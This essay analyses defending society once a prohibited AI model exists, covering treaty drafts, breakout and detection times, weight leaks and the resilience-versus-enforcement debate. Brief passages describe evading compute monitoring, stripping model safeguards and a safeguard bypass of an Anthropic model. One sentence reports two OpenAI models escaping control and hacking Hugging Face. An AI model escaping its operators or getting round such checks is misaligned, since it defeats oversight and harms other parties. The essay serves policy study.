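# Societal defence after a prohibited AI model has been trained

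## What remains possible once a prohibited model exists

Researchers and some politicians have called for international agreements to limit which AI models anyone may train. During training, a developer runs a model through enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, and the amount of computation used roughly indicates how capable the model will be. A training limit forbids or caps training, usually by the amount of computation used. A prohibited model is one whose training breaks such a limit.

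A cap on training can fail because one party may exceed it in secret, and the others may find out only after the run has ended. They can no longer prevent the model from being trained, but they can still reduce the harm that follows, for instance by hardening computer systems, strengthening biosecurity and watching for misuse. These are examples of societal defence, which means measures outside the model that reduce the harm done with it at a given level of capability and spread. Much of the literature calls this adaptation. Resilience is a society's capacity to carry out such measures in time.

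People disagree about how far societal defence can make up for failed enforcement. One worry is moral hazard, where being partly protected against a loss leads people to take less care to prevent it. A government with a good defence plan might put less effort into catching violators. An agreement could also link its limits to defence through a relaxation condition, such as a biosecurity standard that loosens the limits once met.

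### The rules in force in December 2026

As of the start of December 2026, no international agreement caps or forbids the training of AI models, so no model has yet been trained in violation of one.

Some laws impose duties based on the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the main examples. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting from developers who go above 10^26. Neither law forbids a training run. Outright bans have only been proposed, for example in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft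 that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP.

The United States and China, whose consent would matter most, have so far only held talks. Their presidents met three times in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it would not cover training anyway. Trump says he opposes any "globalist regulation"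 of AI. China is more open to oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* discusses a recent setback there for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject.

Companies have voluntarily gone somewhat further. On 30 November Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that the company had postponed the start of training its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he also wants a law allowing authorities to block the training of models that fall short of safety standards, although he considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. On the same day OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews'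 *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). These proposals could eventually lead to a training limit, but they do not currently bind any state.

### How a violation outruns its discovery

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to go from starting a violation to having the finished model. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where the 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Detection time is how long the other parties take to learn of a violation after it starts. The other parties can stop a training run only if detection time, plus the time they need to act, is shorter than breakout time.

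The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on this for a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop work on more capable models, but both keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. A follower that cheats can therefore move faster the longer the pause has lasted. If it starts on the first day, it needs 12 months to draw level with the leader's frozen models. If it starts after a year it needs 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. Suppose it starts after a year and the leader takes ten months to notice:

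| Month of the pause | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both countries stop advancing |
| 12 | The follower secretly resumes |
| 20.6 | The follower draws level with the leader |
| 22 | The leader learns of the secret programme |

Inspectors who need ten months would finish with two months to spare at the start of the agreement, but about six weeks late a year into it. Gan's figures are illustrative, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on further assumptions. In the model, the follower aims to match the leader's capability, whereas a real agreement might use a cap in FLOP. The shrinking margin depends only on chips accumulating while the agreement holds, so an agreement that also froze chip stocks would slow the decline.

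Actual breakout times would vary widely. A party without a suitable data centre would have to build one. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest such construction so far took about four months, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. A party that already has the chips would avoid this delay. The 2026 essay *AI breakout time* recommends limits low enough to ensure a breakout time of two to three years, on the grounds that AI speeds up its own development and any estimate could be badly wrong.

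Detection times vary even more. Where inspectors can meter a data centre's electricity, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a test that catches most concealed training runs within a day. Inspectors can't use this test at sites they don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies finding hidden computing capacity as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as limits get stricter. Rahman concludes from a simulation that developers could exceed several existing and proposed thresholds by spreading a run over many small sites.

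Because monitoring costs money, even a sensible agreement would accept some risk of late discovery. In Gan's model, the least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive catches a secret programme in time in only about 32 percent of cases. That is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as the model supposes, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. Gan admits there is no evidence for the payoffs behind these percentages, but under other values, too, monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating would not reliably catch it.

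### Why a finished model is harder to contain than a training run

A large training run is slow, and if a developer keeps it in one place, it uses enough power and land for satellite images and grid monitoring to reveal it. If inspectors find it partway through, they can have it shut down, leaving the violator with only a partly trained model.

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Each copy works as well as the original, so destroying the original achieves little if another copy exists. People who hold the weights can also change the model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams with access to weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

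Running the model also takes far less hardware than training it did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this difference in one of its proposals for inspectors. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections within the group and only a slow connection to the outside, too slow for a large joint training run but fast enough to send out text. This could be a good check on training, but it would not stop the same isolated group from running a finished model. The amount of hardware still limits how many copies can run at once, so a violator with few chips can do less with the model than one with many.

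Inspectors would have to know of every copy of a model to police its use. Scher and Thiergart call this difficult, and they consider it promising to keep the weights from ever leaving one closely monitored data centre. Other countries can hardly arrange that for a model they have only just heard about.

That leaves them four kinds of response:

- They can try to recover or destroy the copies, which works only while there are few and someone knows where they all are.
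- They can restrict the hardware that runs the model, by controlling chip sales or remote access to chips, as the US Commerce Department did for certain advanced chips on 16 November 2026 (for reasons unrelated to any training limit).
- They can penalise the violator through sanctions or prosecution, or by resuming their own development, which is the response in Gan's model and restarts the race that the agreement existed to prevent.
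- They can build up societal defence, which does not require them to find the weights at all.

Destroying copies and restricting hardware both serve nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models, or the means to make them, from spreading to more people. However, *AI breakout time* notes that deleting the most powerful models sets everyone back only as far as the best model already available for download. If somebody publishes a model above the limit, the essay proposes lowering the number of chips that any one organisation may hold. It is unsettled who would decide to do this, and *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open what should trigger a response to a violation.

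### Who holds the weights

The usefulness of each response depends on who has the model, and four situations need separate treatment.

A government may keep the model secret. Few people then have access to it, and outsiders cannot search the building where it is held. The danger comes from what the government does with the model, or from loss of control, in which the model causes harm by acting against its operators' wishes. Other states can apply pressure and prepare their own defences, but they cannot delete the model without that government's cooperation.

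A company may hold the model, with or without its government's knowledge. Courts and regulators can give a company orders. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, it can also monitor how customers use the model and cut off their access. These measures depend on the government wanting to enforce the limit. If the government privately backs the company, the case is close to that of a secret state model.

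Someone may steal or leak the weights. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company had made it available to researchers on request. After a theft, outsiders may not know how many groups have the file. Companies take this risk seriously. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei gives better security for model weights as a main reason for Anthropic's delay.

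Finally, the developer may publish the weights, making the model open-weight. Anyone can then download them, so nobody can undo the release. Penalties can only discourage others from publishing theirs.

A model can pass from one of these situations to another. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to others, by release, theft or independent training. Independent training is included because people can still know how to make a prohibited model after every copy has been deleted. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. Defenders have to do much of their work during this time.

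### Where societal defence can act

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI model to a harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages written for a particular victim. A developer builds a capable general-purpose model (development), and it becomes available to various users (diffusion). A cybercriminal uses it to automate the writing of spear-phishing messages, aiming to steal sensitive information from an arms company (use). Some of the messages work, and the criminal gets into the company's systems (initial harm). The criminal sells the company's secrets to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

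A training limit acts on a model's development, and nonproliferation acts on its spread. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as taking both as given, so their framework suits a prohibited model even though they did not write it with treaty violations in mind. Three kinds of measure remain.

Avoidance reduces the harmful use itself. In the example, companies could make it harder for criminals to find the names and contact details of their staff. This is deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an act by making it less likely to succeed. Threatening punishment also counts as avoidance if criminals believe the threat, even though the penalty comes after the crime.

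Defence makes the initial harm less likely when someone does use the model. For example, if someone uses it to send phishing messages to a company, trained staff can recognise them and software can flag suspicious ones. The company can also restrict its most sensitive files to a few employees, who need a colleague's approval to open them.

After a company's documents are stolen, remedies can still limit the consequences. If the company planted false documents among the real ones, the foreign state that bought them cannot trust what it has. Governments could also give engineers reasons not to work for that state, since stolen documents are often of little use without people who know how to apply them.

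The sorting depends on the harm chosen. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account from the same group, uses the example of spear phishing for financial scams, where the defence is spam filters and public awareness, and the remedy is insurance or compensation for victims. Remedy is far more promising for fraud than for a weapon design in foreign hands, because money can be paid back.

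Bernardi and colleagues offer a framework for finding measures, but they do not claim that any particular measure works well. Evidence about each one is needed to show how much it helps. The paper describes adaptation as a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking the results. Much of the information for the first step comes from developers who cooperate by registering large training runs, testing models before release and releasing them gradually to a few users at a time. A developer that trains in secret provides none of this, so defenders start on the day they detect the model, or on the day of the first attack, with little idea of what it can do.

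Defenders can start earlier only by preparing for a capability before anyone has it in dangerous form. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, did something like this when they funded work to harden infrastructure against cyberattack, because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread.

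## The case for putting enforcement first

Some researchers think that no preparation of this kind can make up for failing to stop the training run. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, hold this view most firmly. They think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would plausibly wipe out humanity if anyone built it before learning how to control it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reach a similar view about timing but start from the rivalry between great powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

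### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its rules depend on how much computation a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
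| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so under the agreement nobody could train it again. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and they prefer a cap that is too strict to one that is too loose.

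The coalition would enforce the caps by tracking chips. Within 120 days, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for a forbidden run. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory, and the coalition could limit how many are made each year, which would slow the fall in breakout time that Gan's model predicts.

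The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine a cap measured in FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train today.

A party that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the other must provide within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, can order an inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force. The fixed deadlines add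 up to about six days, so in a case of late discovery like Gan's, nearly all the delay comes before anyone complains.

However, the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, avoids this problem with a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority. The draft also lets any state take Protective Actions without first asking the council if there is credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence, or is about to. This applies even to targets that have not signed the treaty. Except in emergencies, the state must first try milder measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans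 or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military action.

The treaty requires the attacker to explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and forbids it from using the attack to take territory or change a government. The council reviews each action afterwards. Other parties promise not to retaliate, though a state that has already broken the treaty to train a model may not feel bound by that promise either.

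### What the drafts offer once training is over

Most of these provisions are useful only during training. In Scher and colleagues' text, a party that discovers a run above the limits must report the run and halt it if it is still going. The clause contains no instructions about the weights of a finished run.

The omission fits their strategy. They write that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained", because after that governments would have to control inference (running a finished model) as well as training. They expect this to be more invasive and much harder to verify. Inspectors may be able to tell that a data centre isn't training a new model, but would struggle to tell whether an existing model is doing customers' office work or helping to design its successor. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for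 this to matter much. Models have improved a lot since then, and the draft's notes warn that checking inference could eventually become impossible.

Published models pose the same difficulty. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the released models, and their limit on further training prevents only large modifications. An open-weight prohibited model would presumably have to be treated the same way.

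The treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes a little further, since it allows Protective Actions against the deployment of superintelligence as well as its development. A state could therefore attack the chips that run a finished model, but it might have trouble justifying the attack. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that anyone developing AI above the limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence, but not that the resulting model is superintelligent, and a model like DeepSeek-V3 plainly isn't. None of its 15 articles covers copies of the weights held elsewhere or calls for governments to prepare societal defences.

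Scher and colleagues consider resilience worthwhile but insufficient in this case. Their agreement leaves some room for it. People could go on using existing models, and research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Strong controls on misuse are also among the conditions they suggest for eventually lifting the limits, so defences would need to be built while the ban holds. If the ban fails early, Scher and colleagues expect leaders to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They don't discuss how far societal defence might ease that choice.

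### Threatened sabotage and nonproliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the capabilities it would rule out and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They expect states to restrain each other through threats instead, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, if a state comes close to dominating the others through AI, or seems likely to lose control of its AI, its rivals will sabotage the project.

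The threats escalate in stages, starting with rivals spying on the project. Rivals may then interfere with it covertly, for example by degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next stages are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting against all this is impractical, partly because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build. To keep a conflict from spreading, they recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals verify which ones only run ordinary AI services.

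MAIM needs no treaty, but it depends on rivals finding the project and disabling it before it nears completion. After that, rivals could still attack the data centres that run the model, but the owner might already have the decisive weapon they had hoped to prevent. MAIM therefore offers little against a secret project that is discovered late, which is also where MIRI's agreement is weakest.

Threats of sabotage are less likely to work on terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation to limit what such groups can get. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, developers would guard their weights, and companies selling access to models would check who their customers are. Developers would only need enough security to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal staff, because keeping out the most capable states could take years and would drive away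 many foreign researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about publication, which would put a model within terrorists' reach, and propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

They are more open to resilience than MIRI is. In their view, nonproliferation can't prevent misuse forever, but it gives governments time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Resilience still has a small part in their strategy. They match six threats from AI to responses, and every response is deterrence, nonproliferation or competitiveness.

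### The argument step by step

The two groups disagree about treaties, but their reasons for acting before a model exists can be combined into one argument:

1. Irreversibility: some harms from AI would be permanent, so no remedy could follow them.
2. One success: an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attempt.
3. Lag: defences arrive later than the attacks they are meant to stop.
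4. Outmatching: a sufficiently capable model could get past any defence that people had prepared.
5. Conclusion: for the worst harms, the only dependable protection is to stop the model from being trained.

Human extinction would be irreversible, but which models could cause harm on that scale is an empirical question. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even AI-assisted bioweapons and the wars that AI might provoke. Their argument that harm could be permanent rests mainly on AI that takes power for itself, so evidence about how autonomous models behave is directly relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues also stress that publishing weights is irreversible, but a model that nobody can recall may still do only limited damage.

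The one-success premise is partly arithmetic. If defenders stop 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If defenders stop 99.9 percent, the chance is still about 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a defence that seems nearly perfect may not be good enough against a catastrophic attack. The same failure rates matter much less for crimes such as phishing, where a single success means one company loses its data. How many people would attempt a catastrophic attack, and how often each defence would stop them, are empirical questions.

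Enforcement has to succeed every time too. Scher and colleagues insist that nobody may build a superintelligence even once, yet they note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Enforcers have an easier task than defenders in one respect, because few organisations can gather thousands of AI chips, whereas any number of people could use a published model.

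The most testable premise is that defences will lag behind attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that critical infrastructure often runs on software that goes unpatched for years or even decades, because operators can't interrupt the system or the supplier has gone out of business. Treatments for a new pathogen would also take time to develop while it spread. But they concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up much better. Scher and colleagues accept that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but they worry about the period before then, when AI can already carry out the attacks. The length of that period will differ between computer security and biosecurity, and defenders can shorten it.

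The most important argument, that defenders would be outmatched, is also the hardest to test. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would take one year, and defences planned for the decade would come too late. They compare people trying to contain the resulting AI to three-year-olds trying to contain an adult. Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence to bring new kinds of weapon, and they consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one would be too difficult to defend against. They give no probability estimate, and current models provide only indirect evidence about weapons that nobody has invented.

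MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that could successfully destroy humanity, so by definition an AI that a defence could reliably stop from doing this would not be superintelligent. Whether a particular prohibited model has reached that level still has to be established. The draft limits are deliberately set far below it, so a violator could exceed them and end up with a model no more dangerous than those people already use. Ordinary defences might cope with such a model, and the outmatching argument would give no reason to think otherwise.

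The argument also assumes that governments can police training more easily than the use of finished models. This seems true at present for large runs in known data centres. But training is getting cheaper, and Helen Toner objects that keeping a capability out of everyone's hands would require increasingly invasive controls. Scher and colleagues see the same trend as a reason to restrict research, because otherwise consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

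If every premise holds, governments should not count on defence against the most capable models, and so should put great effort into stopping training runs. But none of the argument's five steps covers what governments should do after they fail to stop one. The argument therefore gives no reason to neglect defence, unless having a defence plan weakens enforcement through moral hazard.

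## The case for putting resilience first

Other researchers expect any attempt to keep AI capabilities out of people's hands to fail eventually, and would rather put the effort into defence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments can handle AI much as they handled earlier technologies. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is much more worried, and her argument is compatible with some limits on training.

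### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", meaning that people can keep it under control without drastic policies and that its economic effects will take decades to arrive. They expect the effects to be slow because firms have to build products around AI and reorganise their work. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant.

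Slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, though. In a 2026 sequel, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can skip slow organisational change. They instead base their argument about misuse on where defences work best and how hard it is to restrict a capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model work poorly because harm depends on context that the model lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or phishing, and an attacker can split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences at the point of attack. Email filters can defend against phishing, for example, and checks on people who order materials and equipment can defend against biological weapons. Such defences work the same way whether or not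 the attacker's model was legal to train.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent comes from software security. Fuzzers are programs that feed other programs odd inputs until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions of this kind were painful. In the internet's early years, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

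The precedent only helps if someone fixes the flaws the tools find. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) reviews the months after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. New models found more flaws, and found them faster, but organisations did not fix them any faster.

### Why they expect controls to tighten

Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan think it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are public, wealthy states can afford the training, and rivals can match the best models within months.

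A government that wanted to permanently hold back a capability would have to keep extending its controls. It might begin with licences for developers and go on to ban open-weight models, restrict access over the internet, and eventually control what researchers publish or where they work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before any harm has been shown, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A training limit clearly does the first two, but it need not bypass ordinary lawmaking, because a legislature could ratify the agreement and write it into law.

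Advocates of putting resilience first cite the US government's past campaign against encryption software as an example of overreach. The government restricted exports, proposed built-in access for the authorities and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Courts and the executive later undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking. But the comparison is limited, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while the fear about AI is that people will use it to attack others.

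A closer case came in June 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told senior White House officials on 12 June about a way around the safeguards of Fable, another Anthropic model. The White House then placed export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule too complex to comply with and withdrew both models entirely. In the same week, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released comparable models that anyone could download, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

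The episode fits the prediction that controls will grow more drastic and cut off legitimate users. Open models could be restricted next. An article in Lawfare argues that if the government vets models before release, the bar for open-source ones may be prohibitively high, because attackers can remove their safeguards afterwards. An opinion piece is not enough evidence that the Chinese models were comparable. But in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) drew a similar conclusion from a warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He reads it as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can reserve powerful hacking capabilities for well-meaning users.

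Narayanan and Kapoor also call nonproliferation brittle. If a country relies on keeping models scarce, it has few other defences once someone steals the weights or finds a cheaper way to train. But they accept short delays, such as testing before release, to give defenders time.

They argue that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, all of which the US federal government does badly, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies with one order. This is also a problem for their own strategy, because a government that can't manage ordinary policymaking may fail to build resilience just as it fails to enforce a ban.

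Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also depends on AI remaining a tool. They call catastrophic loss of control, or misalignment, a speculative risk, and expect the same downstream defences to help against it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped control and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. A Chinese open-source model then helped with the defence, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but no criminal was behind the attack, which challenges their assumption that AI is only a tool.

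The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, the first being that advanced AI will spread slowly. The project's forecasters expect a profound jump in capabilities, possibly within a few years. If they are right, defences based on the pattern of past technologies could be far too weak.

### Toner's two kinds of target

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could soon make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, that nobody can currently be relied on to stop them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. She disagrees only with their conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

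Her reason rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced models are at a given time. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Training a frontier model takes more computing power each year, so few organisations can do it and governments can watch them. But a fixed capability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year after someone first achieves it.

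Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computation, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into the performance p of the trained model. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. The same money therefore buys a better model each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The same performance also costs less each year, which they call the access effect.

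Training costs can fall very quickly because improvements in chips and algorithms multiply. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At those rates, the same result would become about 160 times cheaper over four years (4 times from chips, multiplied by 40 from algorithms). Actual costs fell by a similar factor. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Language models have been studied less, but the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost.

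Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, governments would only have to watch large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, a government trying to suppress a fixed AI capability would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and what their owners do with them. Toner thinks this would be authoritarian and ineffective.

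### Making use of the buffer

Instead, she wants defenders to make the most of the adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that this buffer starts when people can forecast fairly specifically that a capability will become accessible. That can happen before anyone has built the model, so defenders have more time than if they waited for the capability to appear at the frontier.

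One of the two ways Toner gives to lengthen the buffer is limited delay, in which companies keep their best models private for a while so that open equivalents appear months or years later. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works roughly like this. Just Security reports that Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 founding partners, including Microsoft and Google, and 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws before criminals had a similar model. At least one group nevertheless gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

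The other is better forecasting. Toner praises companies for running trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. She concluded from such work in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. Forecasts of general skill can be fairly accurate over a year. *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent in a year. The leading models reached about 80 percent, and Mythos later scored 93. Defenders need to forecast when a novice could take down a power grid, which is harder than forecasting a test score.

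They would use the buffer for measures such as training the people who operate infrastructure, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Toner offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

She acknowledges that her argument covers misuse but not AI takeover, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in bad hands and none with machines more capable than themselves. Even for misuse, she says, it could fail if progress is very fast and several threats arrive within a few years. It could also fail if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

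Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, objected that defences against engineered pandemics might be so costly that restricting models would have been the only option. Toner replied that restriction won't work, however badly people want it to. She also thinks people exaggerate how inevitable severe misuse is, since some attacks that look easy, such as poisoning a town's water supply after treatment, rarely if ever happen.

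Toner's first reply shows that indefinite restriction is a poor plan, but it doesn't show that adaptation will succeed, and both could fail. Even a few years' delay is worth more where adaptation looks hardest, and her framework allows for such a delay. Her second reply is only partly reassuring about engineered pandemics, because past attackers may have held back for lack of skills that a capable model could supply.

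### Defence alongside controls

Bernardi and colleagues describe defence as a complement to controls on models. They agree that controls weaken as training gets cheaper, and cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 used. Like Toner, they think rules aimed at the leading models may stay workable for longer than those aimed at a fixed level of ability.

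They also think the two kinds of measure help each other. A company that releases a model in stages gives society time to prepare, and a prepared society can allow more useful applications. Removing a model's knowledge of virology, for example, might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists working on disease. They go further than Toner by applying defence to loss of control, but in their example institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. Governments could require human oversight in that case, but this would do little to stop a model that had escaped its operators.

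### If the prohibited model exists anyway

None of these authors wrote with a broken training limit in mind, and their arguments lead to different advice.

A violation of a ban would hardly surprise Narayanan and Kapoor. Their reasoning suggests that governments should respond by strengthening defences rather than tightening controls on everyone else. Much of what they recommend, such as early warning systems and rewards for people who report software flaws, could continue under the ban. But they also want defenders to have powerful AI, partly through open releases, and they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

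A training limit prevents everyone who obeys it from building stronger models for defence. Defenders would have to work with weaker models than the violator's, which is close to the outcome Narayanan and Kapoor warn about when they argue that restrictions can backfire. Pilz and colleagues hope that the leading developers will use their superior models to protect people from weaker ones, but after a violation the violator would have the superior model. Governments could train an equal model for defence, but they would have to break or suspend the agreement to do so.

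The normal-technology view also offers little guidance on what to do if the violator is a state. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, and their examples of misuse mostly involve criminals and terrorists. Spam filters and checks on laboratory orders still help against a government, but a government has more money and patience than criminals or terrorists, and may have its own laboratories.

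Toner's argument is compatible with a training limit aimed at the frontier. She considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to reduce the number of players who can build a world-class computing cluster. She also sees some promise in built-in chip features for verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

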